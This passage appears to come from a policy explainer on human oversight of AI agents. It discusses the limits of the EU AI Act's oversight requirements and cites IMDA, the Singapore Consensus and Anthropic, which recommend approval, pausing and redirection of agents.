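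Meeting all five requirements would not guarantee good oversight. The Act requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily make someone less prone to it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert warns that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all, although people do not always judge AI decisions well.

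Recommendations for agents outside the EU's high-risk uses also call for more than an off switch. IMDA recommends human approval before sensitive actions, which an observer cannot give. The Singapore Consensus calls for people to be able to pause, redirect and reverse an agent as well as stop it. Even Anthropic, which opposes mandatory approval of every action, recommends that products let users redirect an agent when something goes wrong. A developer who still wants to offer level 5 could remove the agent's permission to take sensitive actions, so that nothing it can do requires approval.
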